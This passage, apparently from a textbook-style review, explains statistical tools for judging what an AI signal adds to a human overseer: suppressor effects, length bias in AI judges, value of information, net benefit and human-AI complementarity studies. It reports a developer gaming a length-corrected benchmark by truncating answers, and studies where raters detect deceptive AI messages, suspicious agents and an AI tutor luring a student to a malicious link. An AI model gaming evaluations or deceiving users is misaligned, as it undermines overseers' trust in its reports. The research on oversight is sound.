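AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its normal answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%.

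The researchers then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the judge's preferences from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. When they set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rates, the same concise and detailed versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07).

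This resembles suppression but does not quite meet the definition. Regression gives a suppressor the weight that best predicts the criterion, whereas Dubois and colleagues fitted the weight for length to the AI judge's preferences and used the Arena ranking only afterwards, as a check. The two methods agree if length is unrelated to the criterion, because the best prediction then subtracts exactly the part of the judge's score that length predicts.

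Votes in the Arena are a doubtful criterion for this purpose, because voters respond to style too. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the Arena's operators adjusted for length and formatting, and the ranking changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes their later adjustments for emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) presents a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. These adjustments can separate style from the rest of what voters like, but they cannot establish that style is irrelevant to quality, because the votes are the only measure of quality available.

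*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used a better criterion. It tested reward models, which are AIs that score a chatbot's outputs during training, on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is known to be better. The researchers estimated the average reward for answers of each length and subtracted it. Combined with a simple length penalty, this raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points.

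The method assumes that length is unrelated to quality, as in classical suppression. But on RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. For a reward model that favours long answers, length is therefore a reciprocal suppressor, and part of the gain comes from length itself predicting which answer is right. This also explains why subtracting 1.4 times the estimated effect of length worked best. On one difficult part of the benchmark, choosing the shorter answer is right 90% of the time, so the gain could shrink or vanish on questions where thorough answers are better.

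The closest match to Horst's case involves human judgment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct. Each answer came with one of nine kinds of explanation, which varied in length and in how sure the AI sounded. The researchers balanced the nine kinds across questions, so neither length nor tone was systematically related to correctness.

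Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure". Length was therefore unrelated to the criterion but positively related to the human judgment, which makes it a classical suppressor. Steyvers and colleagues did not run the regression, but the formula implies that subtracting the effect of length would have improved the prediction.

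The improvement would probably have been tiny. If length had correlated 0.30 with people's confidence, removing its effect would have raised R² by only a tenth of its value, and these participants' R² must already have been close to zero.

The AI's tone strongly affected people's confidence even though the researchers had assigned it regardless of whether the answer was correct, so tone was a suppressor in this experiment too. The researchers then simulated an AI that sounded sure only when its internal confidence was high, by keeping only the judgments where its tone matched that confidence. In those judgments, people's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Whether a cue such as "I am sure" is a suppressor therefore depends on how the AI uses it.

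### Whether suppression replicates

Critics have long complained that suppressor effects rarely replicate and mean little when they do. Chance is one reason for caution. In the table above, the AI with a correlation of 0.20 adds only 0.016 to R², and the company would need about 370 answers for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. An AI with a true correlation of 0.30 adds nothing, but sampling error would give it a negative weight in about half of samples.

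A suppressor effect that appears in two groups may still differ greatly in size between them. Pandey and Elliott describe a study of administrators' salaries at educational institutions. Level of education had almost no correlation with salary at either public or private institutions. Adding it to the other predictors raised R² from 0.26 to 0.28 at the public institutions, but from 0.22 to 0.36 at the private ones.

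Measurement error can also produce suppression between two measures of the same thing. Suppose the reviewer and the AI both judge danger from the same faulty transcripts, and the reviewer's judgments correlate 0.50 with the criterion while the AI's correlate 0.20. If their errors were independent, their judgments would correlate 0.10 with each other. If the faulty transcripts raise that correlation to 0.60, the AI's weight becomes −0.16. The negative weight helps the equation cancel the shared error, but it doesn't show that the AI mistakes safe answers for dangerous ones. Fixing the transcripts would remove the gain.

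Some suppressor effects do replicate, however. Pandey and Elliott report on work by Delroy Paulhus and colleagues, who studied guilt, shame and aggression in more than 4,000 undergraduates. People prone to guilt also tend to be prone to shame, but guilt goes with less aggression and shame with more. When both were used together to predict aggression, guilt's weight went from −0.13 to −0.23 and shame's from 0.10 to 0.21. The same researchers found a similar pattern when they used self-esteem and narcissism to predict antisocial behaviour.

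Costello and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors*, found another case of suppression in three community samples totaling 1,487 people. Controlling for either social or economic conservatism strengthened the other's relation to outcomes such as authoritarianism and cognitive rigidity. These results counter the claim that suppression is always a fluke, but they all come from personality and political questionnaires and provide little evidence about how often an AI's signals would behave this way.

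Replication does not prove that an explanation is right, either. Tu and colleagues warn that a badly chosen model can give the same wrong result in study after study. Their example is the theory that low birth weight leads to high blood pressure in later life. Many studies found the expected relation only after adjusting for adults' current weight. In the researchers' simulated data on 1,000 men, birth weight had a correlation of +0.11 with blood pressure, but its regression coefficient became negative after adjusting for current weight. This reversal would recur in any population with similar correlations. But if heavier babies become heavier adults and this raises their blood pressure, the adjustment removes part of birth weight's effect on blood pressure, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

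One can also easily invent a reason for a suppressor after finding it. As an illustration, Pandey and Elliott predicted 90 countries' foreign debt from their death rates and the number of people per doctor. The number of people per doctor had a correlation of −0.008 with debt, yet adding it raised R² from 0.07 to 0.13. They had expected countries with fewer doctors to owe more, but the regression gave the opposite result. One could argue that such countries are too poor to borrow, but if the sign had been reversed, one could have argued that poor health forces them to borrow. Pandey and Elliott tell readers to ignore what the example implies about debt.

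A company can guard against such stories by naming the suppressor and the direction of its effect before looking at the criterion, then testing the equation on fresh answers. It can also copy Steyvers and colleagues' design and show different reviewers long and short versions of the same answer. If the content stays the same, any difference in their scores must come from length. Having both versions also helps with length correction, because if a chatbot almost never gives short answers, the data contain little evidence of how a judge would rate them. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out this weakness and suggests prompting the chatbot for shorter or longer answers.

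AI developers have more reason to exploit a suppressor than questionnaire respondents do. Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could cheat a simple version of their length correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the bad results to shortness, so the win rate rose from 3.7% without the correction to 25.9% with it. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

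## From explained variance to the value of information

R² weighs an error only by its size, regardless of its consequences or where it falls on the danger scale. An AI can therefore raise R² without changing which answers the chatbot company withdraws. Using decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the company can instead measure how much better it could decide with both the reviewer's judgment and the AI signal than with the reviewer's judgment alone.

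### Value as a reduction in loss

A loss function assigns a number to each combination of a decision and a true state of affairs. Leaving an unsafe answer online might have a loss of 7, withdrawing a safe one a loss of 3, and a correct decision a loss of 0. Amin and colleagues use such a function to define the value of any signal S. They start with the average loss of the best fixed decision, which is the one the company would choose if it knew only how common unsafe answers are. They then subtract the lowest average loss of any decision rule that can use S. The result, v(S), can't be negative, because the possible rules include those that ignore S.

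If H is the reviewer's judgment and A is the AI signal, the *marginal value of information* is:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

The bar in v(A|H) means "given", and v(A,H) is the value of having both. The fixed decision cancels out, so v(A|H) is the lowest average loss possible with the reviewer's judgment alone minus the lowest possible with both signals. A real reviewer may fall short of this available gain, for example by counting evidence twice when the AI has also used it.

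With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the criterion's average among cases with the same signals, and the loss that remains is the variance around that average. Writing Y for the criterion:

v(A|H) = Var(Y|H) − Var(Y|H,A)

Both variances are averages over all cases. Dividing v(A|H) by the criterion's total variance gives the rise in R² from linear regression, except that v(A|H) allows any formula, not only linear ones.

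Log loss applies when the decision is to state a probability. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so a forecaster who gave the true outcome a 50% chance loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 25% loses 2. Under log loss, v(A|H) equals the *conditional mutual information*, I(Y;A|H), which is the average number of bits of uncertainty that the AI removes for someone who already knows H. The likelihood ratio test uses the same quantity on a different scale, so the dose checker's statistic of 298 over 1,000 answers converts to 0.21 bits per answer.

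### One AI under three loss functions

Suppose that half of the chatbot's answers are unsafe. The reviewer correctly judges 80% of the unsafe answers and 80% of the safe ones, and an AI correctly judges 70% of each. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the reviewer is right or wrong. Their judgments would divide 1,000 answers into these groups.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Chance of being unsafe |
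|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 280 | 30 | 90% |
| Only the reviewer flags | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| Only the AI flags | 70 | 120 | 37% |
| Neither flags | 30 | 280 | 10% |

If the company only wants as many correct verdicts as possible, it should treat an answer as unsafe whenever the chance that it is unsafe is above 50%. Those are exactly the answers the reviewer flagged, so the AI never changes a verdict, accuracy stays at 80%, and v(A|H) is zero.

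Under log loss, the AI does add 0.077 bits of information. Before anyone looks at an answer, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The reviewer's verdict reduces this to 0.722 bits, and adding the AI's verdict reduces it to 0.645. The company can be more confident when the two verdicts agree and less confident when they disagree. Squared error also improves, from 0.160 to 0.143, which raises R² from 0.36 to 0.43.

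Now suppose a missed danger counts as a loss of 7 and a false alarm as a loss of 3. Withdrawing an answer is worthwhile if its chance of being unsafe is above 30%, the point at which 7 times the chance of danger equals 3 times the chance of safety. With only the reviewer's verdicts, the company should still follow them, since the answers the reviewer passed have a 20% chance of being unsafe, which is below the threshold. It misses 100 dangers and raises 100 false alarms, for a total loss of 1,000, or 1.00 per answer. With the AI, it should also withdraw the 190 answers that only the AI flagged, because their 37% chance of being unsafe is above the threshold. It then misses 30 dangers and raises 220 false alarms, for a loss of 0.87 per answer.

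The AI has cut the company's losses by 13%, but accuracy has fallen from 80% to 75%. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the AI had done harm.

How much the AI adds therefore depends on the decision as well as on the AI and the overseer. With these numbers, the AI is useful if a missed danger is between about 1.7 and 9.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the company should go by the overseer's verdict alone, unless a false alarm is worse than a missed danger by a similar margin. Above it, the company should withdraw every answer, including those that neither flagged, so neither verdict would matter.

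### When two signals are worth more together

An AI's signal can add more value to a reviewer's judgment than it provides alone. By the definition above, v(A|H) is larger than v(A) exactly when v(A,H) is larger than v(A) + v(H). Economists call the two signals complements in this case, and substitutes when the joint value is less than the sum.

The reviewer and the 70% AI can be substitutes or complements, depending on the loss used. Under log loss, the AI is worth 0.119 bits alone and 0.077 beside the reviewer, so they are substitutes, even though their errors are independent. Under the costs of 7 and 3, they are complements. The AI alone is worth nothing, because following its verdicts would cost the company 1.50 per answer, the same as withdrawing every answer. Beside the reviewer, it saves 0.13 per answer.

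Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of at least 50%, neither the doctor nor the AI alone could justify treating anyone. In a population of a million, treating everyone flagged by both would mean treating 490 of the 1,000 sick people and about 100 healthy ones. This result depends heavily on their errors being independent. If the doctor and the AI always wrongly flagged the same healthy people, two flags would mean a probability of less than 5%.

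*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an even purer example. Two signals are the results of separate coin tosses, and the criterion is whether they differ. Either toss alone is useless for predicting the criterion, but the two together determine it. Suppressors are a milder version, since the AI that measured alarming wording had an R² of zero by itself and still added 0.083. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of v(A|H) to v(A) can take any value from zero upwards, so how well an AI performs alone doesn't limit how much or how little it might add to an overseer.

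They also model redundancy by supposing that the human and the AI each average some clues from a large pool of equally informative ones. Suppose the reviewer has 20 clues. One AI has those 20 and 20 more, while a second AI has only 20 that the reviewer lacks. The first AI is a much better judge, but each gives the reviewer 20 new clues, so their marginal values are equal. If developers improve an AI by letting it draw more clues at random from the same pool, the share of its clues that the reviewer already has stays about the same. That share can change if the AI gets a new kind of data, such as readings from a new sensor, or if the reviewer starts looking at different things.

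### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Some ways of scoring a reviewer's or an AI's probabilities reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that an answer is unsafe. If the score is the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome, saying 70% gives an expected error of 0.42 and saying 100% gives 0.30, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty. With squared error, saying 70% gives 0.21 and saying 100% gives 0.30. Under a *proper scoring rule*, no report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster believes. Squared error (the Brier score) and log loss are strictly proper, which means that any other report has a worse expected score.

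Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, sorted 32 measures partly by whether they are proper. They class the AUC as semi-proper because the true probabilities give the best expected value, but wrong probabilities that rank cases in the same order can give it too. Accuracy is improper unless the threshold for acting is 50%, which is rarely right in medicine.

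Researchers tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women and found 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When they corrected its probabilities, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy at the recommended 10% threshold got worse. Anyone who used accuracy to choose between the two versions would therefore have kept the faulty probabilities.

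Any decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the payoff from the decision that would be best if the stated probability were right. The company can therefore write down its costs and score probabilities by the decisions they would lead to.

### Estimating the value from past cases

Guo and colleagues apply this idea in a measure they call agent-complementary information value (ACIV). They use payoffs, where higher is better, instead of losses. If D is the human's decision, V is the new signal and R is the best average payoff that a perfect user could get from the information in brackets, then:

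ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

When V is the AI signal, this quantity equals v(A|H). The researchers can also swap the AI signal and the human's judgment to measure what the human adds to the AI, or let V be a single fact about the case.

To estimate it, the chatbot company would need past answers with the reviewer's verdict, the AI signal and the panel's finding. As before, it trains one model with the AI signal and one without. For each answer, it uses each model's probability to choose the decision with the higher expected payoff. It then scores both decisions against the panel's finding. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. Guo and colleagues advise cross-validating the models.

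They also prove that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, poor calibration can make the estimate too low by at most twice the average calibration error of the model that uses the AI signal. This bound doesn't cover errors that arise because the model is too crude to find the information in that signal. For example, a model that gave every answer the same average probability would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimate of the AI's value would be zero.

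### House prices and other tests of the measure

If ACIV is useful for choosing an AI, people should gain more from an AI with a higher value. The house-price experiment tested this directly, and Guo and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance. The two AIs were equally accurate, but their ACIVs were 4.61% and 2.00% of the house price. (Percentage error is not a proper score, so the researchers also used squared error, which made the ratio 1.8 instead of 2.3.)

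The participants' actual gains were almost the same, at 6.24 percentage points (95% interval 5.99 to 6.50) and 5.96 points (5.68 to 6.24). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple comparisons). The AI with more than twice the ACIV produced a gain about 5% larger, and even that difference may be due to chance.

The experiment also varied the explanations shown with the AIs' predictions. Some participants saw only the predicted price. Others also saw a standard explanation called SHAP, which lists how much each feature of the house raised or lowered the prediction. A third group saw SHAP with highlighting on the features that gave the AI information people tended to lack. The researchers had identified these features from an earlier group's guesses. The table gives the fall in error in percentage points.

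| Explanation | More informative AI | Less informative AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with highlighting | 6.94 | 5.31 |

The whole advantage of the more informative AI comes from the last row. In the other two rows, participants did slightly better with the less informative AI. With the more informative AI, the highlighting significantly beat both alternatives, so the measure helped the researchers design a better explanation. But the measure failed to predict which AI would help people more unless the highlighting also showed them where to look.

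The test conditions were also favourable, since the design guaranteed that one AI had information the participants lacked. Guo and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

They also examined existing data from 1,088 people who judged four kinds of question before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The figures below are in squared error.

| Task | ACIV of the AI | Fall in people's error |
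|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that ACIV predicts how much people improve. That is roughly true for the first two tasks, but the order of the last two is reversed. People improved by a third of the ACIV on the art task and by an eighth of it on the census questions. Four tasks are too few to establish much of a relationship, and they differ in many other ways.

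### X-rays and deepfakes

The chest X-ray demonstration used hospital records instead of volunteers. Guo and colleagues trained five image models to detect signs of heart trouble and tested them on 12,229 X-rays, with two blood tests as the criterion. The human baseline came from the radiologists' written reports, which a program reduced to the labels "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". Every model captured at least 20% of the total available information value that was missing from these labels. The labels also added information to every model.

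The result is a reason to try the models, but it probably overstates what they would add. The program reduced each radiologist's report to one of three words, and everything it discarded counts as something the radiologist didn't know. The radiologists also weren't trying to predict a blood test when they wrote the reports.

The second demonstration used an experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first unaided and then with a prediction from an AI that was about 65% accurate. On a scale from 0% (no information) to 100% (all the information in the judgments, the predictions and seven features of the videos), people's unaided judgments scored about 15% and the AI's predictions scored about 65%. People's revised judgments scored only about 30%, although they could have reached 65% by copying the AI.

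ACIV also helped locate the problem. One of the seven features was a flickering face. Knowing about the flicker would have improved people's judgments a good deal and the AI's predictions much less, which suggests that the AI was already using it and the people were not. An earlier analysis of the same data by Guo and colleagues found that showing people the AI's prediction only slightly reduced how much knowing about the flicker could still improve their judgments. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that point to such features, as the highlighting later did for house prices.

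### Comparing AIs without fixing the costs

A company that doesn't know its costs, or has several uses in mind, can still prefer one signal to another if a perfect user would do at least as well with the first in every decision problem. The first signal is then called *Blackwell more informative* than the second, after the statistician David Blackwell, who developed the comparison in 1951.

The 80% reviewer, for instance, is Blackwell more informative than the 70% AI. Suppose someone rolled a die for each of the reviewer's verdicts and reversed the verdict on a six. The altered verdicts would be right exactly 70% of the time, for unsafe and safe answers alike. The company could therefore do anything with them that it could do with the AI's verdicts alone, and it can't do worse with the reviewer's original verdicts.

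When the criterion is a yes or no, signals can be compared across all possible decision problems without checking each one. Any such problem is equivalent to a weighted mixture of simple choices, each with a single threshold probability for acting, so it is enough to compare the signals at every threshold from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues did this for the X-ray models in steps of 0.01. VisionTransformer came out ahead and Inception v3 came out behind at every threshold, so a hospital could rank those two models without agreeing on how bad a missed diagnosis is.

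Often no such ranking exists. If one checker catches nearly all dangers but raises many false alarms, and another catches only half but raises hardly any, which is better depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. The company also needs to compare what each checker adds to the reviewer's judgment. A checker that copies the 80% reviewer is Blackwell more informative than the 70% AI, but it adds nothing, while the AI may add something. Guo and colleagues adapt the ranking to what signals add by comparing two signals' ACIV at every threshold, given the same human decisions.

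### AUC, net reclassification and decision curves

Medical researchers have argued about increments for longer than AI researchers have, because they constantly propose adding new blood tests and genetic markers to old ones. For many years, their main measure was the change in AUC. Adding the 70% AI to the reviewer's judgment raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.86. The increase is the same whether the two kinds of error are equally bad, which makes the AI useless to the company, or missed dangers are more than twice as bad as false alarms, which makes it useful.

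The AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though every woman's risk would then appear too low for advanced surgery. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* describes two further problems with relying on ranks. A new marker may change the ranking of many people whose risk is low either way, without changing anyone's treatment. It may also greatly change the estimated risk of people near the treatment threshold while having little effect on the ranking.

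Strong markers often barely changed the AUC, so many researchers wanted a more sensitive measure. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* recounts how Pencina and colleagues introduced the net reclassification improvement (NRI) in 2008 and how quickly it spread. The NRI assumes that a good new marker should raise the estimated risk of people who turn out to have the disease and lower it for everyone else. Among those with the disease, the researcher takes the share whose risk category goes up minus the share whose category goes down. Among those without it, the researcher does the reverse, and then adds the two results. Enserro and Miller also describe a continuous version, which has no categories and counts any change in estimated risk.

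The chatbot example shows how badly these measures can go wrong. Adding the 70% AI raises the estimated danger of every answer it flags and lowers the rest. The estimate therefore moves the right way for 70% of answers and the wrong way for 30%, and the continuous NRI is 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. The NRI would be this high even if the AI changed no decisions.

With two categories divided at the company's 30% threshold, the AI correctly moves 14% of the unsafe answers up and wrongly moves 24% of the safe ones up. The NRI is now −0.10, which suggests harm, even though the AI cuts the company's losses by 13% at the same threshold. This NRI is negative because it gives the two percentages equal weight, while the company cares more about missed dangers.

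The NRI is also improper. Hilden and Gerds showed that badly calibrated probabilities can raise it, so it may show an improvement when a marker adds nothing. Van Calster and colleagues call it invalid for this reason.

They recommend *net benefit* instead, which builds in the costs. If t is the threshold probability for acting:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of cases

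For ADNEX, a threshold of 10% means that surgeons would accept nine unnecessary advanced operations to treat one more cancer properly. At that threshold, the model correctly identified 414 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones, giving a net benefit of 0.443. Performing advanced surgery on all 894 women would give 0.428. Compared with operating on everyone, using the model would spare 296 women an unnecessary operation but miss 20 cancers. At nine to one, sparing those women is worth as much as treating about 33 cancers properly, which outweighs the 20 missed. The model's accuracy of 79% doesn't show whether that trade is worthwhile.

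For the chatbot company, t is 30%. Net benefit is 0.357 with the reviewer alone and 0.376 with the reviewer and the AI. Multiplying the difference by 7, the cost of a missed danger, gives the saving of 0.13 per answer, so the increase in net benefit is v(A|H) in different units.

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, so that people who disagree about how bad each kind of error is can use the same plot. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable for ADNEX, and in that range the model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one. The chatbot company could draw one curve for the reviewer alone and another for the reviewer with the AI. The curves would coincide between 37% and 63% and separate on either side, and a buyer would learn much more from them than from a single increment.

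### When nobody knows how good the AI is

All of these calculations need past cases with known answers. The company can compare the AI's scores with the reviewer's on as many answers as it likes, but each finding from the panel is expensive, and a new version of the AI may arrive before the panel has finished assessing the old one.

Byun and Wilder studied what an overseer can still guarantee in that position. In their model, the overseer knows how human judgments relate to the truth and to the AI's predictions, but knows only a lower limit on how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. With full knowledge, the overseer could use any AI signal that isn't completely redundant to reduce squared error. With only the lower limit, the overseer needs a rule that beats the human judgment at every level of AI quality consistent with what the overseer knows.

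They prove that a rule giving the AI positive weight can do this only if any positive correlation between human and AI errors is small enough relative to the AI's guaranteed quality and the noise in the human judgment. In the notation of the regression formula, rYA must exceed rYH·rAH even in the worst case. The reviewer's scores correlate 0.50 with the panel's, and AI 1's correlate 0.70 with the reviewer's. The company can therefore rely on AI 1 only if it is sure that AI 1's correlation with the panel is above 0.35. The threshold for AI 2 is only 0.05 because its scores correlate just 0.10 with the reviewer's.

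On forecasting questions, current models' errors are mostly too correlated with people's for the AI to add much. Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 models with people on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and found an error correlation of 0.96. After recalibration, the AI forecasts added nothing to the human ones. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and combining the human and AI forecasts reduced the error by about 3%.

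The researchers then tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors differ from people's. Only one attempt produced a negative correlation (−0.34), by telling the AI to reason as a contrarian on the social science experiments. The AI's squared error rose by almost a quarter, but the error of the combined forecast was now 6% below that of people alone.

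## Comparing human and AI errors item by item

Byun and Wilder's results depended on how much human and AI mistakes overlap. When every answer is either right or wrong, an evaluator can measure this by sorting the items into four cells, according to whether the human was right and whether the AI was right, and counting the items in each cell.

### The four cells

Shi and colleagues did this for 3,957 items from eight datasets. In some, the rater had to decide whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously. The researchers recruited 416 raters online and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. The table compares these unaided answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. (The researchers picked tasks that both people and models often get wrong,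 so the error rates are higher than in everyday use.)

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The *opportunity* is the share of items that the humans got right and the AI got wrong, here 12.7%. The *risk* is the share that the AI got right and the humans got wrong, here 15.5%. A rule that sometimes replaces the AI's answer with the human one gains accuracy when it does so on opportunity items and loses accuracy on risk items. Replacing every answer would gain 12.7 percentage points and lose 15.5, so the humans' accuracy is 2.8 points lower than the AI's.

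An *oracle* is an imaginary rule that picks a right answer whenever either source has one. It would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Its gain over the better single source is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. On the household-robot tasks in the test set, for example, people were right 84.7% of the time and Sonnet 78.3%. The opportunity was 10.0% and the risk was 3.6%, so the oracle would beat people alone by 3.6 points.

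Two sources can have the same accuracies as these and very different cells. If human and AI errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 37.5% × 34.7% = 13.0% of items. They were both wrong on 22.0%. Those 9 extra points of shared error come straight out of the opportunity and the risk, each of which would otherwise be 9 points larger. The error correlation puts the overlap on the usual scale:

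error correlation = (share both wrong − h × a) / √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

Here h and a are the human and AI error rates, and the result is 0.39. (Unlike the error in a numerical score, an error here is just a wrong answer.)

### A hybrid that beat both of its parts

In hybridisation, people and an AI judge separately, and a rule combines their judgments or chooses between them. Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences that were written by Google's Gemini chatbot and that trained fact-checkers had marked accurate or inaccurate. Their AI searched the web and checked each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was the majority result, and its confidence was the share of checks that agreed with it.

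The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same majority, which is still below the AI.) The hybrid rule kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the human one. People were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences this sent to them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That gain of nearly 11 points is 1.6 points over the whole set, so the hybrid scored 89.3%.

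The researchers then gave raters AI help with the uncertain sentences. Separate groups tried nine versions of the assistant, and only one significantly improved individual accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. This version showed the AI's search results and selected quotations but withheld its reasoning and verdict. Raters who used it were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict reached about 85% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

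In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of raters given evidence-only help was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the hybrid's accuracy to 91.3%.

The evidence is stronger for the hybrid than for the help given to raters. Only one of nine results was significant, at p = 0.023, and that could easily be luck. The follow-up also readmitted people who had done the task before, so practice may account for part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. A later wave makes this more likely, because by then unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the hybrid reached 90.3% without help. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

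Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they scored it on, which inflates the result. The threshold worked again in the later wave with new ratings, but the sentences were the same.

### Two attempts on a wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested hybridisation on reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, long stories, fact-finding and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The opportunity was the 8.9 points that perfect choices would have gained, and the risk was about 28%. The best hybrid beat the AI by 0.4 points, or about four items, and the researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

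They also tried two kinds of assistance on the items where the AI was least confident. Showing raters the AI's two likeliest answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from items the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant, and raters adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

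In the other method, the AI split each question into subtasks and people answered the ones it was unsure about. This helped with questions that required several separate lookups, but the method got all 17 deception items wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a student to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The AI split the question about this transcript into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

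Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, with an oracle gap of over 12 points. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the hybrids averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. This average gives a dataset of 58 test items as much weight as one of 1,227. When all the test items were pooled, a very simple rule, using whichever source was more consistent, beat both Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash by 0.9 points, with margins of error that exclude zero. For Sonnet, that is about 7% of what the oracle would have gained.

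AI assistance barely changed raters' overall accuracy, but it changed which items they got right. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | Unaided | With Sonnet's candidates | Unaided | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
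| Items that AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's candidates, the opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7%, a drop that the top row alone doesn't show. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. But similar drops with two methods and two models are hard to attribute to an unlucky batch of raters.

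### Why the fact-checking hybrid worked

In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI's accuracy fell faster than people's as its confidence fell, so people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by contrast, found that the AI's confidence was low mostly on questions that were hard for everyone. On the items where the AI was least confident, the human majority scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%, so handing all of those items to people would not have improved accuracy.

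That study also had a much larger gap in accuracy. When the risk is three times the opportunity, a rule that overrides the AI must avoid the risk items very reliably just to break even, so it made sense that the researchers' rules left 93% to 99% of items to the AI. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC about 0.50). Recalibration can't fix that, because it doesn't re-rank the items.

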